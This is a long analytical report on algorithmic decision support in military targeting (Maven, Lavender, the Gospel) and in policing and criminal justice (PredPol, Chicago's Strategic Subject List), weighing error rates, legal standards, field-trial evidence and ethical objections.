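# Algorithmic decision support in military targeting, policing and sentencing: the tools and the ethical objections

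## What algorithmic decision support is and who formally decides

Algorithmic decision support is software that scores people, ranks places or proposes targets for an official who then decides what to do. Armed forces use it to draw up lists of people and buildings to attack. Police forces use it to choose where to patrol, and judges and parole boards consult it before deciding whom to release. Well-known examples are Lavender, which Israeli intelligence reportedly used to mark men in Gaza as suspected fighters; Maven, a US military programme that picks out possible targets in sensor data; and COMPAS, a commercial tool American courts consult that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. In all of these uses, a person such as a commander, police officer or judge formally makes the decision.

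The ethical dispute is largely about how much it matters that a human formally decides. The evidence on this is uneven. Researchers have audited police and court tools against official records and run experiments with the people who use them, while most public knowledge of military systems comes from leaks, officials' accounts and journalism.

### Support, automation and autonomy

A decision support system is software that produces a score, ranking, alert or recommendation for a person who formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute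 SIPRI, lists three jobs such a system can do, though some systems do only one. It can describe (flag the relevant minute in ten hours of drone video), predict (forecast where enemy troops will move) or recommend (nominate a target).

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People decide in advance what type of target it may attack, in what area and for how many hours, and the weapon then determines the specific target, time and place. With decision support, as Blanchard and Bruun describe the difference, a person makes the specific decision. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a support tool leads to harm only if somebody believes the output and acts on it.

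The civilian counterpart of the autonomous weapon is the fully automated decision, which takes effect without anyone looking at the case. An example would be a speed camera system that sends out fines without an officer checking the photograph. The European Union's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive bars police and prosecutors from making decisions with adverse legal effects solely by automated means, unless a law permits it and gives the affected person at least a right to human intervention.

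Suppose an air-defence battery's software classifies a fast object as an incoming missile and will fire in eight seconds unless one of the crew presses cancel. The US Department of Defense would call this an autonomous weapon rather than decision support. Its definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. Specialists call this arrangement a human *on* the loop, as distinct from a human *in* the loop, where a person must approve each action before it happens.

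If the default is reversed, so that the battery fires only if someone presses *fire* within eight seconds, the same equipment has a human in the loop. The crew still have the same screen, the same eight seconds and no other way to check what the object is. The change matters because the battery no longer shoots if the operator freezes, but the operator knows no more about the target than before.

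Some systems fall on both sides of this line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does. The auto-fire mode has a practical use against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers. An older US Department of Defense directive, replaced in 2023, allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against such attacks, but never to select human beings as targets.

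Governments do not agree on how to classify these systems. The United States classifies a weapon by what its operator has authorised it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Altius drones that could apparently run a whole mission alone but that, by the manufacturer's account, wait for an operator's decision before they strike, which makes them semi-autonomous by design and by policy. A United Nations expert group uses a different criterion. In September 2026 its chair explained, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, that the group's working characterisation is based on what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its primary function. On that reading, a battery with an auto-fire mode would seem to count as autonomous even when its crew keep it in manual.

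Neither test catches a third case, in which a person has the formal power to refuse but hardly ever uses it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a support tool can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. They attribute this to speed and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), decision support systems do not "make" decisions but often influence them significantly. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, go further and argue that the reported Israeli tools already do core targeting work, so "support" understates their role. A judge with a crowded docket and a recommendation on the screen could end up in much the same position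 as the battery crew, even though nobody calls a bail court's software autonomous.

### From data to action

Most of these tools follow the same chain in both fields: data, labels, a model, a score, a threshold, a list or alert, a human decision, an action. People make value judgements at nearly every link, several of them long before the official sees anything.

Algorithmic decision support begins with data. A pretrial risk assessment, which gives a judge a score to help decide whether to release an arrested person before trial, typically draws on age, past arrests and missed court dates. A targeting tool may draw on phone locations, intercepted calls and drone video. Counting arrests that never led to a conviction may well improve a risk assessment's predictions, but the developer also has to decide whether using them is fair.

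The model learns from labels, the answers attached to past cases. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but no record of that exists, so developers commonly use records of whom the police arrested again. Military labels can be even less reliable. Blanchard and Bruun describe tools that nominate a person because the pattern of his daily life correlates with that of other suspected targets, which means that the labels may themselves be suspicions. Someone also has to decide whether "member of an armed group" covers a cook, a payroll clerk or a police officer on the same payroll. That is a legal and moral decision, and it is already built into the data when the tool reaches its users.

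The model is the rule that turns data into a prediction. Its developers decide how heavily to penalise missing a dangerous person during training, relative to flagging a harmless one, and treating the two errors as equally bad is also a choice. The model produces a risk score, a number that estimates the likelihood of a rearrest, a missed court date or, in war, membership of an armed group.

A score leads to action only once someone sets a threshold, the level above which the tool flags a person or place. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous people but flags more harmless ones, so setting it requires a judgment about how bad each mistake is, which cannot be made from data alone. In practice, the threshold may depend on capacity instead. For example, a police force with six patrol cars may send them to the six highest-ranked places.

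The output then reaches a person as a list or an alert, and its presentation matters. The same defendant can be described as "high risk" in red letters or with the sentence "police rearrested four in ten people with this score." Blanchard and Bruun note that a support tool can mislead its users through its design, without any malfunction, because its purpose is to simplify a complex situation.

By the time the official decides, the institution has settled how long the official has, what other information is available, whether departing from the recommendation requires a written reason, and what happens if the official does nothing. The action comes last, and the score does not determine it. The same flag could lead to jailing a defendant or texting him a reminder of his court date, and in war it could lead to a bombing or another week of surveillance.

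Some tools cover only part of the targeting process. Wood and colleagues distinguish intelligence processing, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images, from target nomination, and argue that objections to one often do not apply to the other.

### Counting the errors

In this example, with invented figures, 10 out of 100 people have the property that a tool is meant to detect. The 100 might be arrested people, 10 of whom the police would arrest again before trial if a judge released them, or men in a district, 10 of whom are fighters.

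| | Has the property | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 (false positives) | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the property, here 10%. A false positive is a person or object that the tool wrongly flags, such as a civilian on a list of fighters. A false negative is one that the tool should have flagged but did not. In this example, there are 9 false positives and 2 false negatives. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

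This tool sorts 89 people out of 100 correctly, but more than half of its flags are wrong. A tool that flagged nobody would sort 90 correctly. An official therefore learns very little about a particular flagged person from a claim of "89% accuracy" alone. The official needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the property. It tends to be low when the property is rare, because even a small error rate among the many people without it produces many wrong flags.

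The table is also hard to fill in. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see whether he would have stayed out of trouble if released, so he cannot be counted as a false positive. After an air strike, establishing who was killed may require an investigation that never happens.

### The legal minimum in war

Three rules of the law of war bind those who plan or carry out an attack, whatever software they use. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so an attack is judged by what the attacker could foresee rather than by the final death toll. Precautions in attack requires planners and attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target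 and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

The three rules are set out mainly in articles 48, 51, 52 and 57 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, but the core of all three rules also binds states as customary law. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It does not quantify doubt, so it sets no minimum positive predictive value for a target list.

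Armies apply these rules over the course of a targeting cycle. Doctrines divide it up differently; Blanchard and Bruun condense several published ones into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack.
3. Units carry out the mission, which includes finding the target and attacking it.
4. Analysts assess the result.

In practice the phases overlap, and the process loops back to earlier ones. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision support is used in the second, third and fourth, for instance to nominate targets, track someone already on a list or estimate damage. Its use in the first is probably still more hoped for than real. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. A wrong entry from the second phase can therefore look like an established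 fact to people in the third, when they have the least time to question it.

The law does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law of war lets people rely on automated tools within limits, and that legal responsibility stays with humans. US Department of Defense policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that this policy contains no "human in the loop" requirement, although officials and commentators often attribute one to it.

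International talks on autonomous weapons have made a little progress. In September 2026 the UN expert group adopted by consensus a report that includes a requirement of control and human judgement, as its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the conference gave governments two years to work out an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But for a tool that only proposes targets, the legal minimum is still the three rules, plus whatever each army's own policy adds.

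### The legal minimum in criminal justice

Criminal procedure has named standards of proof, which differ from one decision to the next. The table gives the usual rules in the United States, home to many of the best-studied tools. The standards vary in other countries and among American states.

| Decision | Who makes it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Where to patrol | Police commanders | No standard of proof; to stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion about that person |
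| Arrest | Police officer, sometimes with a judge's warrant | Probable cause to believe that the person committed a crime |
| Bail | Judge | In federal courts, clear and convincing evidence of danger to hold someone as dangerous; a lower standard for risk of flight |
| Sentence | Judge, after a conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt; for most other facts that affect the sentence, more likely than not |
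| Parole | Parole board | Varies by state and leaves wide discretion; no constitutional right to early release |

The strictest standard in the table applies to guilt, which concerns a past act, and risk scores have no proper role in deciding it. They are used where the standard is lower or vaguer and the question is about the future, such as where trouble will occur, whether a defendant will return to court, or how long a prisoner will remain dangerous. It is odd to require "clear and convincing" evidence that someone *will* do something, and a risk score can seem to provide it.

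In both fields, a person with power over others acts against one of them because software put that individual, or the place where he happens to be, into a category. The categories differ in a way that bears on almost every objection to these tools. Those used in a target list mostly concern the present, such as whether a man is a fighter. Attackers could in principle find this out by looking harder, and they have a duty to verify it where feasible. A bail score is a prediction of what a person will do if a judge releases him. No further investigation on the day of the hearing could settle whether the prediction is right, and if the judge detains him, no one will ever learn what he would have done.

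## Tools that recommend military targets

The best-documented targeting tools are American and Israeli. American officials talk fairly freely about their main system, usually to praise it, while the Israeli military disputes much of what its intelligence officers have told journalists anonymously. No outside researcher appears to have checked either country's tools against a record of the people and buildings that strikes hit.

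### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, under the marine colonel Drew Cukor, to mark people and vehicles in drone video using computer vision, which is software that learns from labelled pictures to recognise objects in new ones. Drones were recording more footage than analysts could watch, and the marks would show them where to look. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the project's backers worried about China's military and wanted AI to make American warfare faster. She says they also hoped it would make attacks more accurate and protect civilians.

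Even marking people and vehicles was hard. An object might cover only three pixels. Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the early algorithms could not. Microsoft, one of the contractors, at one point reduced its categories to people and vehicles. As Manson points out, the aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, and the label "person" does little to help an army distinguish fighters from civilians. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog's summary of an investigation by The Intercept, her book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%.

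Google was the project's first big partner. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company pulled out in 2018. Palantir, a data analysis company, stepped in and built the Maven Smart System, the platform that American forces use today. Manson compares it to Google Earth: a map of the war covered in dots, each with coordinates, an elevation and a note of what is there and whether it is friend or foe. Military Times describes functions that go well beyond a map. In rough order, the system:

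1. combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display;
2. detects objects in them and classifies some as possible targets;
3. ranks the targets by strategic importance;
4. recommends a weapon for each and draws up a plan for the strike.

The published accuracy figures cover only the detection of objects, not the nomination of targets. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The current algorithms may well be better, but even perfect detection would not establish whether a truck belonged to a militia or a farmer.

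Military Times reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites people who told the BBC that Claude also sorted very large amounts of information, helped identify possible targets and prepared one-page reports for superiors. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety engineering, told PBS that earlier military AI was very different because developers trained each model for one task on data specific to that task. Testers can show a tank detector a thousand images and count its mistakes, but it is much less clear how they would score a legal justification, since two competent lawyers could disagree about it.

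Claude is no longer part of the system. The Pentagon confirmed in October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute with the company over limits on military use. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The replacements come from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

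### Maven in the Iran war

The largest known use of Maven began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping to identify and strike more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a conference that the total reached 13,000 in 38 days, according to DefenseScoop's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

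None of these numbers is a count of targets that software chose. Manson says that the first day's total was "not exclusively down to AI", and Military Times reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that period. Some coordinates came from older databases that people had compiled. According to press reports, these included the coordinates of a school in Minab where a strike killed well over a hundred people. An opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus claims that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, but "supported" could mean that an algorithm found the target or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's map.

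Palantir's claims about the speed of its own product deserve similar caution. In March 2026 Sankar said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By October he was comparing 50 people working for two weeks with one person working for four hours. The first version implies that the old method took at least 1,300 person-weeks, and the second implies 100. A military source gives a smaller ratio. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then ran the agency responsible for Maven's imagery algorithms, said that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of 2003. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, quotes him in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

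By late 2026 Maven was standard equipment in the American armed forces. A 2024 contract was meant to provide access for thousands of users in five regional and functional commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. Manson counted only some 25,000 accounts in late March, so either some of the figures are wrong or they measure different things. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the services to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it a regular budget line instead of year-to-year funding. Since 1 October Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get accounts, and Palantir's contract is now capped at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands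 Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

### Ukraine and NATO

American allies use Maven too. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States used Maven's algorithms to search for Russian equipment and passed the results to Kyiv as "points of interest". It avoided the word "targets" because it did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. In one case Manson relates, the Ukrainians received a tip about what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher and hit it 18 minutes later. Results elsewhere were mixed. According to Airwars, snow, thick foliage and decoys hinder the system.

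Ukrainian companies also build their own semi-autonomous drones. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of these companies, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to the outlet leave the final decision to strike to a human operator.

NATO acquired the Maven Smart System in March 2025, as reported in Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). In November 2026 Poland agreed to buy it for about $300 million over five years, according to The Insider's *Польша купит у Palantir ИИ-систему для анализа данных с поля боя*.

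### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Israel's best-known tools grew out of a shortage of targets. The air force ran out of places to bomb in the 2014 Gaza war, so in 2019 the military set up a targeting directorate. The air force ran out again in the 2021 war. The directorate's main tool, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that resemble known enemy sites and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on.

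Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the directorate's "machine" produced 100 targets a day once it started up in May 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Other accounts of the 11-day war that month attribute only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck to the Gospel. Kohavi may have been counting all of the directorate's targets, including those found by people.

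The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reviewed the 2021 war and found a flaw in the Gospel's training data. The data had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of non-targets, because the military had thrown away the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. A model trained on a hundred weapons stores and no bakeries cannot learn which features the two share. The institute's vice-president hoped that the military had since fixed this, but nobody outside the military seems able to confirm it.

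Lavender identifies people instead of buildings. Most of what the public knows about it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whose testimony the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024 and shared with the Guardian. By their account, Lavender processed surveillance data to find men who resembled known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point it listed 37,000. The military checked a sample of the names, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved Lavender for wide use. The meaning of that figure depends on how the military drew the sample and whom it counted as a member.

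In earlier wars, the officers said, the staff discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser signed off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, their superiors pressed them for more targets, and the process became much faster. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. Airwars quotes him as saying he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another defended the practice, saying that an army at war has no time to examine every junior fighter in depth and has to accept the software's margin of error.

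A third program, which its users called Where's Daddy, tracked men already on the list and sent an alert when one arrived home. Men are easy to find at home, where their families also live. Two of the officers said the air force typically attacked low-ranking men with unguided bombs, which destroyed the whole house, under rules that permitted a set number of civilian deaths per target.

The combination matters more than any one of the tools because Lavender's errors carried over into Where's Daddy. Lavender supplied a name, for which Where's Daddy supplied a time and a place. If Lavender had wrongly listed a civilian, Where's Daddy could work as intended and still lead to the bombing of his house.

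In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz obtained internal military documents about Server in the Sky, a system that runs on computers inside Israel's Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets during the flight and selects which findings to send to commanders or ground troops, before any analyst has seen the footage. If a drone loses sight of a target, the system transfers tracking to another drone. Haaretz reports that Israel used it extensively in Gaza and later over Iran.

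### What the Israeli military denies

In a statement to the Guardian, the military called some of the claims in the 2024 testimony baseless and said that others showed a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law.

| Officers' testimony | The military's reply |
|---|---|
| Lavender marks men as suspected members of armed groups | The military uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist |
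| Lavender produced a list of up to 37,000 potential targets | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
| Officers approved names in about 20 seconds | Directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions |
| Strikes hit low-ranking men at home and killed their families | Forces strike only military targets and operatives, and they follow the rule of proportionality |

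The two sides contradict each other less than they first appear to. The reply about verification describes what the directives require, while the officers described what they did under pressure, and an army can have a strict rule that its staff routinely ignore. The replies about Lavender itself depend partly on definitions. A database that cross-references phone records, contacts and movements and then links a man to Hamas comes very close to "identifying" him, even if the military reserves that word for the analyst's conclusion. Likewise, the list could guide the bombing without anyone calling the 37,000 people on it "confirmed".

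Whether analysts really checked the names is a question of fact, and the evidence is thin on both sides. Six anonymous officers cannot show how common 20-second approvals were across the military. The officer who defended Lavender adds some weight to their testimony, since he had no obvious reason to invent its margin of error. The military could release the design of its sample check, or logs of how long analysts spent on each name, without exposing any individual source, but it has not done so publicly. The officers' account is more detailed than the military's but remains unverified.

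### The case for the tools

Armed forces give three main reasons for using such software. The first is information overload. A modern military collects far more imagery and intercepted communication than its staff can review, so they can miss targets that appear in the data. Sorting this material is a reasonable job for software, even if it is worse than a good analyst at judging any single image, because the analyst will never get to most of the images.

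Second, speed matters because a mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes of firing, and a correct identification that arrives an hour late has no military value. The 18-minute strike in Ukraine is an example. A staff that once needed a week to prepare 50 targets and now needs a day could spend the other days checking them, or it could prepare 300 more. The reporting on both countries mostly suggests that the saved time went to preparing more targets. An official who had worked on targeting in earlier Gaza operations told the Guardian that the military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members and now seemed to attack suspected members' homes regardless of rank. Commanders made that choice, but it would have been much harder to carry out if analysts had needed to find each man by hand.

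The third reason, and the most important for the ethical argument, is that better information should lead to fewer civilian deaths. People involved in Maven seem to have believed this. Clarifai, a start-up, joined the project after Cukor argued that precision would improve results on the battlefield. Manson also met people who felt burdened by past American mistakes and wanted to prevent more. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Israeli military makes a similar claim about precision.

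Some evidence suggests that such tools could reduce civilian harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) examined thousands of past incidents in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how strikes came to kill civilians. In one, a pilot mistook a place where there were civilians and friendly troops for the location of a reported threat and attacked it. Software that compared the reported location with the pilot's aim point might have caught the mistake. An Israeli military source told the Guardian about a tool with a similar aim. It estimates how many civilians remain in a building before a strike and displays green, yellow or red. The source called it very accurate, but nobody has published a test of it.

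Tools that detect civilians or signs of a human mistake tend to give commanders a reason to wait, unlike systems that find targets. Maven's early algorithms detected people and vehicles, and a higher detection rate gives commanders more things to attack as well as a clearer view of each.

Whether an army uses software to protect civilians also depends on its staff. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 the US defence secretary cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and reduced the team that assesses civilian casualties in the Middle East from ten people to one. An article in Lawfare argues that the military already has tools to reduce civilian harm, and that the problem is how the Pentagon selects targets, with or without AI. If that is right, better software alone will not help much.

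### Barisha and Somalia

Evidence about what happened to civilians after the military introduced Maven is scarce. The most substantial attempt to gather it is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. It draws on Manson's reporting that the military introduced Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, years before most outsiders knew it was used in combat.

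In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle on a nearby road that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The strike killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

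As far as the published account shows, Maven made no error at Barisha when it detected a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, a person mistakenly concluded, in the middle of a dangerous raid, that the people inside were a threat. Yet without the detection, the three men might well have driven home. This complicates the claim that accuracy protects civilians, because software that finds more vehicles also finds more vehicles with civilians in them, and someone could misjudge each one.

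Airwars has long kept a record of alleged American strikes in Somalia, so we can compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts below come from the investigation, as reported in Bot Mutiny, and the rate in the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
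| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The number of civilian deaths roughly tripled, but most of the rise came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to a higher toll per strike. The evidence for the higher toll is weaker, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, so the gap between one in seven and one in five could easily be chance.

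The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions, The Intercept (2019) reported. Until then a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Afterwards American forces could attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, without the earlier requirement that the person also pose a threat to the United States, according to The Nation. The new rules also moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower-ranking commanders, according to Oladipo (2026) in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*.

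Each of these changes would be expected to increase strikes and civilian deaths even without new software. The two causes also cannot be separated by date. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes more than a year under the old rules and several months under the new ones, while the "after" period has the looser rules throughout. A review of 884 air operations in four countries linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*.

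The figures do not show how Maven affected the number of deaths. It may have raised the number by helping forces find more people to attack under rules that now allowed it. It may have made no difference, or it may have saved some lives, if the looser rules alone would have led to more deaths. Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase. He concludes only that there is no evidence that it reduced harm, which is fair. Advocates who say that such systems protect civilians have had several wars in which to collect that evidence, and they have not published any that settles the matter.

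A proper comparison would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and against similar targets. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find them. The military later admitted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian that night. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and the Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had. The military then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among those the official had described.

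## Tools that inform policing, bail and sentencing

The best-known tools in policing and the courts predict where crime will happen, list people likely to be involved in it, match a camera image to a name, or score a defendant for a judge.

### Predicting places: PredPol

PredPol grew out of an analogy with earthquakes. Aftershocks cluster near a large earthquake in the days that follow it, and burglaries behave a little like this, because a burglar who has got into one house may well come back or try the neighbours. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a police district into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and calculate an expected crime rate for each box at time *t*:

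rate(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the box, at times *tᵢ*. Each adds a boost that fades with time, and ω determines how fast. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, that θ is 0.3 and that ω is 0.1 per day. Just after a burglary, the rate jumps to 0.05 a day. A week later it is about 0.035, and after a month it is almost back to normal. Even the peak rate is equivalent to only one burglary every 20 days.

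No record shows which burglary led to which, so the software must estimate this too. It calculates the probability that each past crime was an "aftershock", uses those probabilities to update μ, θ and ω, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. It then ranks the boxes, and officers get a map of the top 20 at roll call. The inputs are the type, time and place of reported crimes, with no names, so the forecast misses crimes that victims never report.

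The maps changed less than the earthquake analogy suggests. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. Only 27% of the boxes a human analyst chose reappeared the next day. The analyst followed recent crimes, while the algorithm mostly sent officers back to places with chronic crime.

### Two field trials

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst both drew up maps, and officers received one set at random without knowing that there were two kinds. The algorithm's boxes contained about 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on days when officers used its maps, while the analysts' boxes contained 2.2% on days when officers used theirs. The boxes covered roughly 1% of the land or less,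 so both methods beat chance, but more than 95% of these crimes happened outside them.

The trial's best-known result, a 7.4% fall in crime, is relative to having no patrols in the boxes, not to the analysts' results. The researchers estimated how a division's daily crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. On analyst days, it was associated with about half a crime fewer, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

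This does not show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. Going by the published figures, the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. The raw totals hardly differ either, with 346 of these crimes in the Foothill division on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Using patrol time to measure the effect is also a problem, because the trial randomized which maps officers received, not how long they patrolled. Officers visited the boxes when they had no calls to answer. They would have less time for this on days with a lot of crime, so patrols could look effective even if they did nothing.

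Five of the seven researchers also had a stake in the result. Two had founded PredPol and three sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses. None of this makes the accuracy figures wrong, and choosing the maps at random was a good design, but the evidence for better forecasts is much stronger than the evidence for a reduction in crime.

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a different model in 2012. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of RAND, an American research institute, published the evaluation in 2014. The model used past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in a block over the next month. The map showed blocks with a 40–60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red. The evaluators paired six districts by crime level and randomly chose one from each pair to use the maps. Both groups had overtime money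 for special patrols, but the control districts sent their patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered.

The trial found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The police also did not carry out the plan as designed. The monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy never took place. Police in two of the districts looked for people breaking local ordinances, asked residents about burglaries and followed up tips, while those in the third concentrated on drugs and truancy. Total patrol effort fell by more than 60% over the trial.

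During the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in the two districts that shared a strategy fell by 35% relative to the control districts. The maps, the tactics, the extra hours or some combination may have caused the drop. If the tactics caused it, a city could have had the same benefit from an ordinary crime map.

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, citing their budget. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and acquired some of its technology, and sells its own software for planning patrols.

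### Listing people: Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago police began developing a list of people, rather than a map of places to patrol, to reduce gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) explain in *Predictions put into practice* that the first version was designed to predict who would be *killed*. It counted how often the police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. It also counted arrests alongside people whom the police had arrested with a later victim. Recent arrests counted for more, and the estimated risk rose at an increasing rate as these links accumulated.

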